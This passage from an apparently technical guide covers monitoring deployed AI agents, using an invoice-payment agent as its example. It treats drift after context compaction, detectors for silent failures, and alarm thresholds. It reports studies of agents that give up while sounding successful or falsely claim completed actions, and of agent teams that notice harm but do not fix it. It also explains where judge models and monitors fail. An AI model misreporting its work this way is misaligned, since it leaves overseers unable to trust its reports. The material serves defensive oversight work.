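Task success does fall when agents rely more on the summary for information. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), summaries cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and agents completed only 46.0% to 68.5% of tasks they had reliably solved before, depending on which model wrote the summary. The invoice agent is closer to the coding agents because its progress is stored in the company's accounts. It could keep paying invoices efficiently after forgetting which ones to hold.

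#### Checking the summary

This failure is easier to monitor than other kinds of goal drift because compaction happens at a known moment. The framework should record each compaction as an event, with the full text of the summary. Without this record, a judge model might evaluate the agent as if it could still read the manager's instruction to hold a payment, because the instruction remains in the trace.

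The monitor can then check the summary against a list of standing instructions. A simple program can do this if the framework copies the instructions word for word. Chen's version of this method, which adds the rules back after every compaction, reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to extract the instructions and attach them to the summary, which kept more than 90% of them. Extraction is more useful for instructions that come up in conversation, because nobody has put those on a list.

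The company can also store rules where compaction doesn't affect them. In Chen's tests, violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message that the framework preserved, but rose by 50 points when it was an ordinary user instruction. For payments, the safest place is outside the agent. If managers record holds in the accounting system and the gateway checks for them, the agent can't pay a held invoice even if the hold is no longer in its context.

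### A drift figure that comes from a simulation

The most specific estimate available of how soon agents drift comes from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) modelled how agents might behave in 847 simulated workflows and reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and that task success fell by 42%. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions rather than from observations of real agents, so a company can't use them to predict when its own agent will drift. The paper also uses three different thresholds for drift in different places.

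Rath's *Agent Stability Index* could in principle be measured on real traces. It combines twelve measures, including tool choice, agreement between agents and how often people have to intervene. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Rath weights them in four groups and treats an index score below 0.75 in three consecutive windows as drift.

For the invoice agent, such an average could hide the change that matters most. The measure of human intervention has a weight of only 0.20/3, or about 0.067. If it fell from 1 to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall to 0.93, far above the alarm threshold. The company would do better to run a separate CUSUM on each important measure.

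In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose measuring how much each message helps predict the next, which should fall if part of the system stops passing on information. In recorded dialogues, replacing a message with one from another turn lowered the measure by about 90%. They have not yet tested whether it detects drift in practice, or how many false alarms it would cause.

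### Stopping early and sounding successful

A *silent failure* is a run in which the agent doesn't complete its task but causes no error and ends with a fluent message. The invoice agent might fail to find a purchase order, tell the buyer that it is "following up with the supplier", and stop. The agent has done nothing forbidden, and each step looks like ordinary work.

#### Measuring distance from successful runs

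In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect such failures without labelled examples. They used 660 runs of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Only 64 runs succeeded, judging by the final state of the database, and these served as the trusted runs. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal.

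Their detector uses the model's activations just before each action. From the trusted runs, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation. The score of a new step with activations *h* is

*z* = ‖(*h* − μ)/σ‖ / √*d*

where *d* is the number of activations and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. For example, if there were only four activations and they lay 1, −1, 2 and 0 standard deviations from their means, the score would be √(1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/√4 ≈ 1.22. A typical step from a trusted run scores about 1. The score of the whole run is that of its most unusual step. When testing a trusted run, the researchers left it out of the reference.

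They compared this detector with several others on the same runs:

| What the detector uses | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in activations | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.670 | 0.592–0.750 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 |
| Rare transitions in a graph of the run | 0.619 | 0.565–0.670 |
| Similarity of text to trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 |
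| Judge model (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 |

The activations did best, but counting steps came fairly close, and the two intervals overlap. Failing runs tended to be longer, and a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step. After Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for transcript length, the activation detector's AUROC fell to 0.679. A vendor that reports an AUROC of 0.7 for detecting failures should therefore also report a step counter's AUROC on the same data.

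However, step counts are not reliable for every type of task. They worked much better on the airline tasks (0.769) than on the retail tasks (0.585), where failing runs were often no longer than successful ones.

The text detector's performance depended on which model wrote the customer's messages. In a related test, replacing that model lowered the text detector's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. The invoice agent's text monitor might also get worse if many suppliers started using a new program to write their emails.

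The hardest cases are failures without even a tool error. On 73 such failures and 62 successes, the activation detector did slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720). The text detector's AUROC of 0.582 could have been due to chance.

The judge did so badly partly because it called 99% of runs failures. About 90% of the runs had failed, so this was usually right, but it didn't help to identify the few successes. Ranking the runs by the judge's stated probability of failure didn't help either. A stronger judge might do better than this one, which was a fairly small model given no examples to learn from.

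Even the best detector would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 25% of the runs it flagged would be real failures if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. These figures imply that it detects about 63% of failures, so for the invoice agent it would flag about six of the ten bad runs and about 1,000 good ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to rank runs for human review.

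The detector's performance stayed stable with as few as five trusted runs, and it remained useful when about 30% of the supposedly trusted runs were failures. But each new agent and type of task needs its own reference, and the company needs access to the activations.

#### Why judges believe false claims

Some silent failures include a false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied these *false successes* in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families, using tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming it had done something, such as issuing a refund, when the database showed that the task was not complete. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

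Judge models were poor at telling false successes from real ones. Advani tried five judges with five kinds of prompt, and the highest AUROC, 0.640, came from removing the agent's final message. Giving the same judge the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not improve on this.

The judges seem to have relied on confident language. They rated runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully processed" as much more likely to be complete, whatever had happened. As a result, they were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success.

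A simple classifier based on word and word-pair frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Advani reports that reviewing the 10% of runs the classifier scored highest would find 72% of false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's scores.

The gap between 72% and 13% exaggerates the classifier's advantage, because the two percentages come from different mixes of runs. The judge's test had about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Reviewing 10% of these 200 runs means reviewing 20, so even a perfect judge could have found only 21% of the false successes. In the classifier's test, only about 7% of runs were false successes, so a perfect classifier could have found them all by reviewing 10%. The AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.64 are a fairer comparison, and they still favour the classifier.

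Half of the runs the classifier flagged were real successes. If it had the same error rates on the invoice agent's work, it would flag about 540 good runs a day and find seven of the ten bad ones, assuming all ten were false successes. The classifier would also need labelled examples from the company. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, and vice versa, the best type averaged an AUROC of about 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised this to about 0.8.

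Advani also found false successes in a second collection, where coding agents used apps for email, shopping and payments. The agent claimed success in 76% of the failed runs in which it reported a result. For this collection, the classifier used only the sequence of calls, and the telltale pattern was reading many records but changing none before claiming to be finished. The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 measures how well it distinguished false successes from failures that the agent admitted, but a company would mainly need to distinguish false successes from real ones.

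#### Comparing claims with records

The company can check many of the invoice agent's claims directly against records, without using the classifier. If the agent reports a payment, the bank statement should show it. If it says it has referred an invoice, the invoice should be in somebody's queue, and if it says it has emailed a supplier, the mail server should have the message. A program can make these comparisons for every run.

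Independent checks may also discourage false claims. In the telecom tasks in Advani's study, the simulated customer could check the state of the system too, and only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks. Advani treats this effect as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks let the customer check, and telecom tasks differ in other ways.

Classifiers and activation detectors are more useful for claims that no record can quickly confirm or refute, such as "I compared the invoice with the contract and found no problem". A trace can show that the agent opened the contract, but not that it read the right clause.

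### When every agent conforms and the group fails

Suppose the company splits the invoice agent's work among three agents. A reader agent extracts the details, a matcher compares them with the purchase order and delivery record, and a payer sends the money. The reader can't make out an account number, so it passes on its best guess, marked "please confirm". The matcher's instructions cover only amounts and goods, so it checks those and approves the invoice. The payer's instructions are to pay whatever the matcher has approved, so it sends the money to the unconfirmed account number.

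Each agent has followed its instructions, and a monitor that checks each one against its own baseline finds no deviation. The company required someone to check the account number, but didn't assign the check to any of the three agents. Limits can fail in a similar way. Three payers that may each send €100,000 a day can together send €300,000 without any exceeding its limit.

#### Diffusion of responsibility

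Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how much such gaps matter. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and each coder was responsible for one part of the program.

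The teams' programs usually missed more patients with sepsis than the single agents' programs did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with a team for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower for Claude Opus 4.7, and 35 points lower for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points lower for Opus 4.1 and 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6.

A good result on one task did not predict a good result on another. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't infer how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent or of the team on different work.

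The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for others to solve. They had a judge model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of the single agent's advantage remained after accounting for these behaviours:

| Behaviours accounted for | Single agent's remaining advantage |
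|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The gap shrank most when the researchers added attempts to fix the problem, which suggests that teams often noticed harm but did not try to fix it. However, the size of each drop depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the behaviours.

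This is good evidence for the explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The analysis is correlational. The judge also had each run's final result when it labelled the transcripts, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study covers only Claude models.

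Having agents review each other's work often failed to close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by 31.8 points, more than the single agent's original advantage.

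A monitor can check for the same behaviours. For the three invoice agents, it could require that some agent looks up the account number before each payment, and that every "please confirm" is answered before the invoice moves on. These rules apply to the group, so the monitor must combine the three agents' traces, using the invoice number to link them. It must also detect when a required event doesn't happen, which monitors of individual agents will miss if no particular agent was told to produce that event.

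#### Monitoring the graph of interactions

A combined trace can be drawn as a graph. In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) make each agent and tool a node, and each message or tool call an arrow between two nodes. They first draw the connections that the system's design allows, then add the actual messages and calls as the agents work. Their monitor checks three things:

- **Nodes:** whether each agent keeps to its role and each tool behaves as specified.
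- **Arrows:** whether a message contains suspicious instructions or changes a task without permission.
- **Paths:** whether a sequence of steps matches a known dangerous pattern, even if each step looks harmless.

For the invoice agents, the monitor would detect a message sent directly from the reader to the payer, because the invoice should go through the matcher first. It would miss the unconfirmed account number, which takes the normal path from reader to matcher to payer, unless it also checked what the matcher did with the number.

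A language model proposes the dangerous paths, and human experts review them. He et al. decided against treating every unexpected path as dangerous because this would cause too many false alarms. As with other written rules, the monitor may therefore miss a failure that neither the model nor the experts thought of.

The evidence for SentinelAgent is thin. The paper describes two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One, in which the monitor detected attacks that the researchers had constructed. It reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and neither case study includes agents that fail without an attacker.

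Naagarajan and Streif's results suggest caution about relying on the shape of a graph alone. Searching for rare transitions had an AUROC of only 0.619, because an agent that gives up early often leaves an ordinary graph. Those runs involved single agents, but a team that omits a check could also leave an ordinary graph.

A graph is probably more useful for showing whether a required connection exists. The company could require every payment to have a path back to a supplier-file lookup, by any agent, for the same invoice, and have the gateway refuse payments without one. The gateway would then block a payment based on the reader's guess, even though all three agents had followed their instructions.

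## Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose payments to new bank accounts rise from 20 a day to 40, and the monitor raises an alarm. Six checks help to show whether the cause is benign drift, manipulation or an emergent failure. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with the result that would favour each cause:

| Check | Benign drift | Manipulation | Emergent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
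| List recent changes to the model, instructions and tools | An approved change explains the deviation | Someone changed a tool without approval | An approved change had an unintended effect |
| Rerun fixed test tasks | Same results as before | Same results as before | Worse results |
| Compare like tasks with like | Only the mix of tasks has changed | Behaviour has changed for a few suppliers | Behaviour has changed for many suppliers |
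| Compare similar agents | Agents with the same new work also changed | Only agents that read the same source changed | Agents with the same model or tool changed |
| Trace the source of the arguments | A trusted record | Text that outsiders can write | No source at all |
| Replay the run without the suspect content | The deviation may disappear, but the content was genuine | The deviation disappears | The deviation remains |

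No single result is conclusive, and the checks can take days. If money may be going to the wrong people, the company should meanwhile have a person approve every payment to a new account.

### Changes to the model, instructions or tools

The company should first list what changed shortly before the deviation began. The judge model may have changed too, which the company can test with reference items. An approved change made just before the deviation is the obvious candidate, but the timing may be a coincidence. The evidence is much stronger if the deviation ends when the company reverses the change.

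The company's list won't include changes that its provider makes, and these can happen even when the version number stays the same. Willison describes an example in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. In August 2025, an upgrade to the software that runs the models degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. He notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number, and that complaints about degraded models often prove unfounded.

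Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but more than three weeks later, after a routine change in how the servers shared traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but the company did not immediately connect the two.

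A similar problem affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug repeated at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | The agent forgot its reasons, repeated itself and chose odd tools |
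| Instruction to write short messages | April 16 to 20 | Coding quality fell |

Each of these failures began with a deliberate change, but they were emergent because Anthropic did not intend the loss of quality. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. An investigator who stopped after finding one would have missed the other two. After reversing a change, the company should therefore check that the whole deviation has disappeared.

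### Rerunning test tasks

Worse results on the same test invoices suggest that the agent or something it depends on has changed. Unchanged results suggest that the real invoices have changed, whether because of new work or an attack.

An unchanged result is weak evidence against a small or rare problem, though. For several weeks, Anthropic tested the instruction to write short messages and found no regression. It found the harm only later, when it removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effects and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop. The company would need about 1,800 test runs before the change and 1,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87% with an ordinary two-sided test. A rerun, like a test before release, can also miss a rare fault.

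Test conditions also have to match real use. Anthropic's staff often used a different build from the public's, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. In the example log, the agent waited over two hours for a person to approve the €14,200 invoice. A test that approves every invoice immediately would not have triggered the bug.

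### Comparing like tasks with like

A change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the agent. Suppose the agent looks up an exchange rate for 60% of foreign invoices (type A) and 10% of domestic ones (type B), because some domestic suppliers also bill in foreign currencies. Foreign invoices then grow from 40% to 64% of the total:

| | Foreign invoices | Domestic invoices | Overall use of the tool |
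|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% of invoices, 60% use the tool | 60% of invoices, 10% use the tool | 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 30% |
| After | 64% of invoices, 60% use the tool | 36% of invoices, 10% use the tool | 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.10 = 42% |

Overall use has risen by 12 percentage points, although the agent treats each type of invoice exactly as before.

In practice, the mix and the agent may both have changed. For each type of task, let *w* be its old share of all tasks, *w*′ its new share, *r* the old rate of tool use and *r*′ the new rate. Then

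change in overall use = Σ (*w*′ − *w*) × *r* + Σ *w*′ × (*r*′ − *r*)

The first sum is the part of the change due to the new mix of tasks, and the second is the part due to different behaviour on the same type of task. If the agent had also begun to use the tool for 70% of foreign invoices, overall use would be 48.4%. The mix would account for 12 points of the increase, and the remaining 6.4 points would still need an explanation.

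A change in the mix of invoices can also hide a change in the agent's behavior. If foreign invoices grew to 64% while the agent's use of the tool for them fell from 60% to 41%, overall use would stay at about 30%. A monitor of the overall rate would raise no alarm, even though the agent had stopped looking up many of the exchange rates it needed.

The comparison misleads when the types are too broad. If most foreign invoices used to come from euro countries and now come from Poland, the agent will look up more exchange rates for foreign invoices even though it has not changed. An attack may also cause the new mix. If a fraudster registers as dozens of new foreign suppliers, the agent can pay false invoices while its behaviour on each type of invoice stays the same.

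A dispute about Claude Code shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether a change came from the mix of work or from the agent. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse 234,760 tool calls from their own work. The agent read 6.6 files per edit up to mid-February but only 2.0 in mid-March. The analysis linked the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting changed only the display of the reasoning.

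The user's work had also changed. In February, the user ran one to three parallel sessions on two parts of a project, and in March, at least five to ten sessions across ten projects. Anthropic's account confirms that quality problems began on March 4, but the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, so the three changes can't explain the whole decline. Comparing the ratio for similar tasks within each project would have shown how much of the decline came from the change in the user's work.

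### Comparing similar agents

If several agents deviate at once, the likely cause is something they share. Suppose the company has a second agent that uses the same model to check expense claims. If both agents start making more mistakes, the company should suspect the model or a shared tool. If only the invoice agent does, the cause is more likely to be its instructions, its memory or the invoices.

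The cause of an alarm is easier to find if the agents reach the model by different routes. The 2025 misrouting affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A company that used the same model on two platforms might have noticed the difference. In the 2026 case, companies that called Anthropic's models directly were unaffected, which suggested the fault was in the surrounding software rather than the models.

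However, a shared cause doesn't always make agents deviate together. In the 2025 case, once the wrong type of server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too, so one user could have had serious problems while another with an identical agent had none. An attacker can also make an attack look like a fault in the model by emailing the same false notice to every agent.

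### Tracing the arguments and replaying the run

The next two checks examine individual runs. For payments to new accounts, the company should trace where the agent got each account number, using the provenance checks described earlier. If a number appears nowhere in what the agent read, that suggests the agent invented it. In a customer service example from Naagarajan and Streif, an agent requested an exchange for order "#W0000000", which it had never looked up. A number from the supplier file can still be false, as in the earlier case of the fraudulent invoice.

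A trace may suggest that an email caused a payment, but it can't show what the agent would have done without the email. To test this, the company can restart the run just before the agent read the email, once with the email and once without it. The replays must use simulated tools so that they send no real payments.

Because agents behave partly at random, one replay of each kind isn't enough. If the agent pays the new account in 18 of 20 replays with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email almost certainly caused the payment. But if the agent follows the email's instructions only 2% of the time, the company needs about 150 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once.

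*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same idea to the agent's own steps. It has the agent choose one step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Choosing an early step again also changes everything that follows, so the method includes a rule for deciding which step was responsible. The paper validates the method on synthetic cases with known causes, so it is still unclear how well the method works on real failures.

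Replay can mislead if the model or the data have changed since the original run. Removing a whole email may also remove information the agent needed, so it is better to replace only the suspect sentence with a harmless one of similar length. Even a clear result doesn't show whether the email was genuine, because a real notice that a supplier has changed banks would affect the payment just as a false one would. The company would still have to phone the supplier to check.

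### How well failures can be located

Researchers have tried to automate part of this work with programs that identify the *decisive step*, the one that made failure unavoidable. But many failures have no such step. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, the agent usually gave up while it could still have succeeded. They labelled the point where it gave up as decisive, which is usually at the end of the run.

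Giving up counted as the decisive step, so a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right in 67% to 96% of failures in the three groups of runs where giving up was most common. None of the methods the researchers tested on those groups did better. GPT-4o tended to pick an early cause instead. When the researchers told another judge model, Mistral-24B, that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one group and from 5% to 31% on another. Many of its earlier errors therefore came from a different understanding of "decisive".

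Naagarajan and Streif also looked for decisive steps that they could verify by replay. After each step of a failed run, they checked whether the correct remaining actions could still bring the database to the required state. The decisive step was the one after which this was no longer possible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one. On a set of 38 verified failures, the best rule based only on a step's position was right 44% of the time. Random guessing was right about as often (43%) because the runs were short.

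The share of verifiable failures varies with the task and the agent, from 0% for one agent on airline tasks to 87% for another on telecom tasks. It also depends on the definition. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% if a correct repair had to pass the tests, but 52.4% if the repair only had to fit the changed files.

These findings change how to read published scores. A method that locates 80% of failures may be worse than always naming the last step, while one that locates 30% may be impressive where position gives little away. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting the gain over the best simple rule:

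gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based only on position

They applied this to Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs by teams of agents, in which people labelled the mistaken step. The table includes the results from the original Who&When paper and from two later systems, CORRECT and RAFFLES:

| Share of steps correctly identified | Automatically generated teams (126 runs) | Hand-built teams (58 runs) |
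|---|---|---|
| Best simple rule | 15.9% (first step) | 12.1% (last step) |
| Best original result | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |

The best original result was worse than the simple rule on the hand-built teams. It was better on the automatically generated teams, but the difference could be due to chance, and always naming the second step scored slightly higher, at 26.0%. RAFFLES did clearly better than the first- and last-step rules on both sets, so it is possible to locate failures by reading the run. But it named the wrong step in about half the runs of one set and nearly three quarters of the other.

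Better labels would help. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labelling steps by hand is expensive and often ambiguous. In another collection that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% of runs had more than one labelled error. *ReCast* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its creators inserted an error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This method gives stronger evidence that the labelled step caused the failure, but inserted errors may not resemble natural ones, especially those in which an agent gives up.

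For the invoice agent, a program that names a step can at best show a person where to look first. When a payment is stolen, the decisive step is the payment itself, but the cause may be an email the agent read three steps earlier. If the agent has failed to pay an invoice, it is usually more useful to ask which required event is missing than which step was wrong.

### When behaviour cannot settle the question

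Different causes can produce the same behaviour. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied how to find AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. They use the term *behavioural twins* for two programs that behave identically but differ in identity. For example, one script might get commands from a language model and run them, while its twin gets the same commands from an ordinary web service. A detector that uses only behaviour must either flag both programs or miss the agent.

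Canale and Soulis compared detectors on 12 synthetic agents, three other AI programs and nine harmless programs. Two rules based on the programs' processes and connections flagged every harmless twin of an agent. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs. The test was small and used a single computer. The researchers acknowledge that finer details, such as message timing, might distinguish real agents from real scripts.

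Even perfect identification of an agent would not show whether the company had approved it, because approval depends on the company's policy. Similarly, the calls to the bank to pay the 2,000 invoices early would look the same whether the finance director ordered the payments to earn a discount or a clerk ordered them without authority. The company can tell the difference only by checking who gave the order and what that person had permission to do.

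### Accepting, restricting or stopping

After these checks, the company has three options. It can accept the change and update the baseline, restrict the agent, or stop it.

Accepting requires the most evidence, because a mistake makes the monitor treat the problem as normal. Before updating the baseline after an alarm, the company should apply these rules:

- Identify an acceptable cause that explains both the timing and the size of the deviation. Failing to find a bad cause isn't enough. If the mix of invoices explains 12 points of an 18.4-point rise, the other 6.4 remain unexplained.
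- Check a random sample of the unusual runs against evidence from outside the trace, such as phone calls to suppliers.
- Change only what the cause affects. If foreign invoices have become more common, update their share but keep the old rate of exchange-rate lookups for each type.
- Keep runs from the alarm period out of the training data until someone has confirmed them.
- Run the old baseline alongside the new one for a while and record where their verdicts differ.

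Keeping the old baseline while waiting for confirmation may make detection only slightly less accurate. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's choices more random, their failure detector had an AUROC of 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a new one. They tested one modest change to one agent, and a larger change could make an old baseline much less useful.

The company needs less evidence to restrict the agent, because it can easily lift the restriction. A credible risk of harm is enough, even if the cause is unknown. The MI9 framework of Wang and colleagues, tested only on synthetic traces, has four levels of restriction. The first adds monitoring and human approval for risky decisions. The second lets the agent finish its current task but not plan new ones, the third removes some of its tools, and the fourth moves it to a simulated environment where its actions have no outside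 effect. For the invoice agent, requiring approval for the 40 daily payments to new accounts would contain the suspected problem while other payments continued.

Stopping the agent makes sense if serious harm is continuing or likely and a narrower restriction can't contain it. This would be the case if the agent had found a way to pay without going through the gateway, or if false account numbers had entered the supplier file and nobody knew which ones. But an abrupt stop can also do harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that stops halfway through a transaction and leaves the firm exposed to losses. The company should therefore record which payments the bank has already accepted, so that nobody sends them again, and have people handle urgent invoices. Before restarting the agent, the company should replay the runs that caused the alarm and confirm that the correction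 prevents the deviation.

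## Setting the alarm threshold when bad runs are rare

Finding the cause of an alarm can take days, so the company can investigate only a limited number of alarms. Most monitors give each run a score, and the company chooses the *threshold* above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. Only 0.1% of the invoice agent's runs are bad, so even a monitor that does very well in tests will mostly flag good runs.

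### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A share *bd* of all runs are bad and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are good and raise one anyway. Therefore

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to computer break-ins. In the paper's example, a small office network logs 100,000 events a day, two of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and have a precision of about 2%.

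The same thing happens with monitors of agents. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors on runs by coding agents, some of which did things like stealing data. A judge model running on GPT-4.1-mini detected 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged 5.6% of the good ones. With these rates, a day of the invoice agent's work would look like this:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
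| Bad | 10 | 9.5 |
| Good | 9,990 | 559 |
| Total | 10,000 | 569 |

The precision is 9.5/569, or 1.7%. In StepShield's main test set, 8.1% of runs are bad. At that base rate, the same monitor's precision would be 60%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 60%, so a buyer needs to know the base rate behind a precision figure.

The calculation is quicker in odds, because an alarm multiplies the odds that a run is bad by *d*/*f*, which is about 17 for this judge. The odds for an invoice run rise from 1:999 to 17:999. For half of the alarms to be real, *d*/*f* would have to be 999, which means a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% at the same detection rate. Detecting every bad run would raise the precision only from 1.7% to 1.8%. Axelsson likewise concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

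### Measuring a low false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard even to measure. The judge's 5.6% comes from flagging six of only 108 good runs, so the true rate could easily be from 3% to 12%. For the invoice agent, that means between about 260 and 1,160 false alarms a day.

A second judge, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, flagged one of the 108 good runs (0.9%) and detected 88% of the bad ones. For the invoice agent, this would mean about 100 alarms a day, 9% of them for bad runs. But one false alarm in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. To be 95% confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to test it on about 3,000 good runs without a false alarm.

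The false alarm rate also depends on which good runs are used to measure it. On another, larger set with 639 good runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged 36.4%. The rate for a monitor with 847 fixed text patterns fell instead, from 77.8% on the smaller set to 18.6% on the larger. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had developed the patterns on the same templates that produced the larger one. The company should still measure the rate on its own invoices.

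Whoever sets the threshold should also check whether a published error rate is per tool call or per run. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.4% per tool call for its check on Claude Code. If the check erred independently on each call, it would flag about 2.4% of good six-call runs.

### A threshold from trusted runs

One way to limit false alarms is to score the trusted runs and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them score above it. With 10,000 trusted runs and a target of 0.1%, that means ten runs score above the threshold. But if the sample happens to contain unusually few high-scoring runs, the real false-alarm rate will exceed the target.

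Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, add a safety margin. They sort the scores of *n* good runs from lowest to highest and use the score at the smallest rank *k* for which

P(Binomial(*n*, 1 − α) ≥ *k*) ≤ δ

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it because of an unlucky sample. With 10,000 trusted runs, α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, so four runs lie above it instead of the ten that make up 0.1% of the sample. With fewer than 2,995 trusted runs, even the highest score gives too little assurance, and the rule raises no alarms. With α = 5%, 59 runs would be enough.

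A strict threshold makes the monitor miss more bad runs. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every bad run at the chosen threshold, as Gao's probe did.

This method is also very sensitive to bad runs among the trusted ones. Suppose the company skips the confirmation and uses all 10,000 runs from one day, including ten bad ones. If the monitor scores every bad run above every good one, the bad runs have the ten highest scores, and the threshold becomes the fifth-highest score. The monitor would then miss about six in ten similar bad runs in future.

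The limit on false alarms holds only while new work resembles the trusted runs. If month-end invoices look stranger than others, they will cause more false alarms. The company could set a separate threshold for them, but it would need another 2,995 trusted month-end runs.

### Alarms during a run

When a monitor checks a run after every step, each check is another chance of a false alarm, as with a significance test repeated daily. E-valuator controls the false-alarm rate across the whole run.

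The method starts with a *verifier*, a model that scores each step of a run, usually by how likely the run is to succeed. The company needs past runs with known outcomes, both good and bad, and splits them into two groups. With the first group, it fits a simple statistical model for each step that estimates the chance *g* of success, given all the scores so far. If π is the share of past runs that succeeded, the evidence against the run after step *t* is

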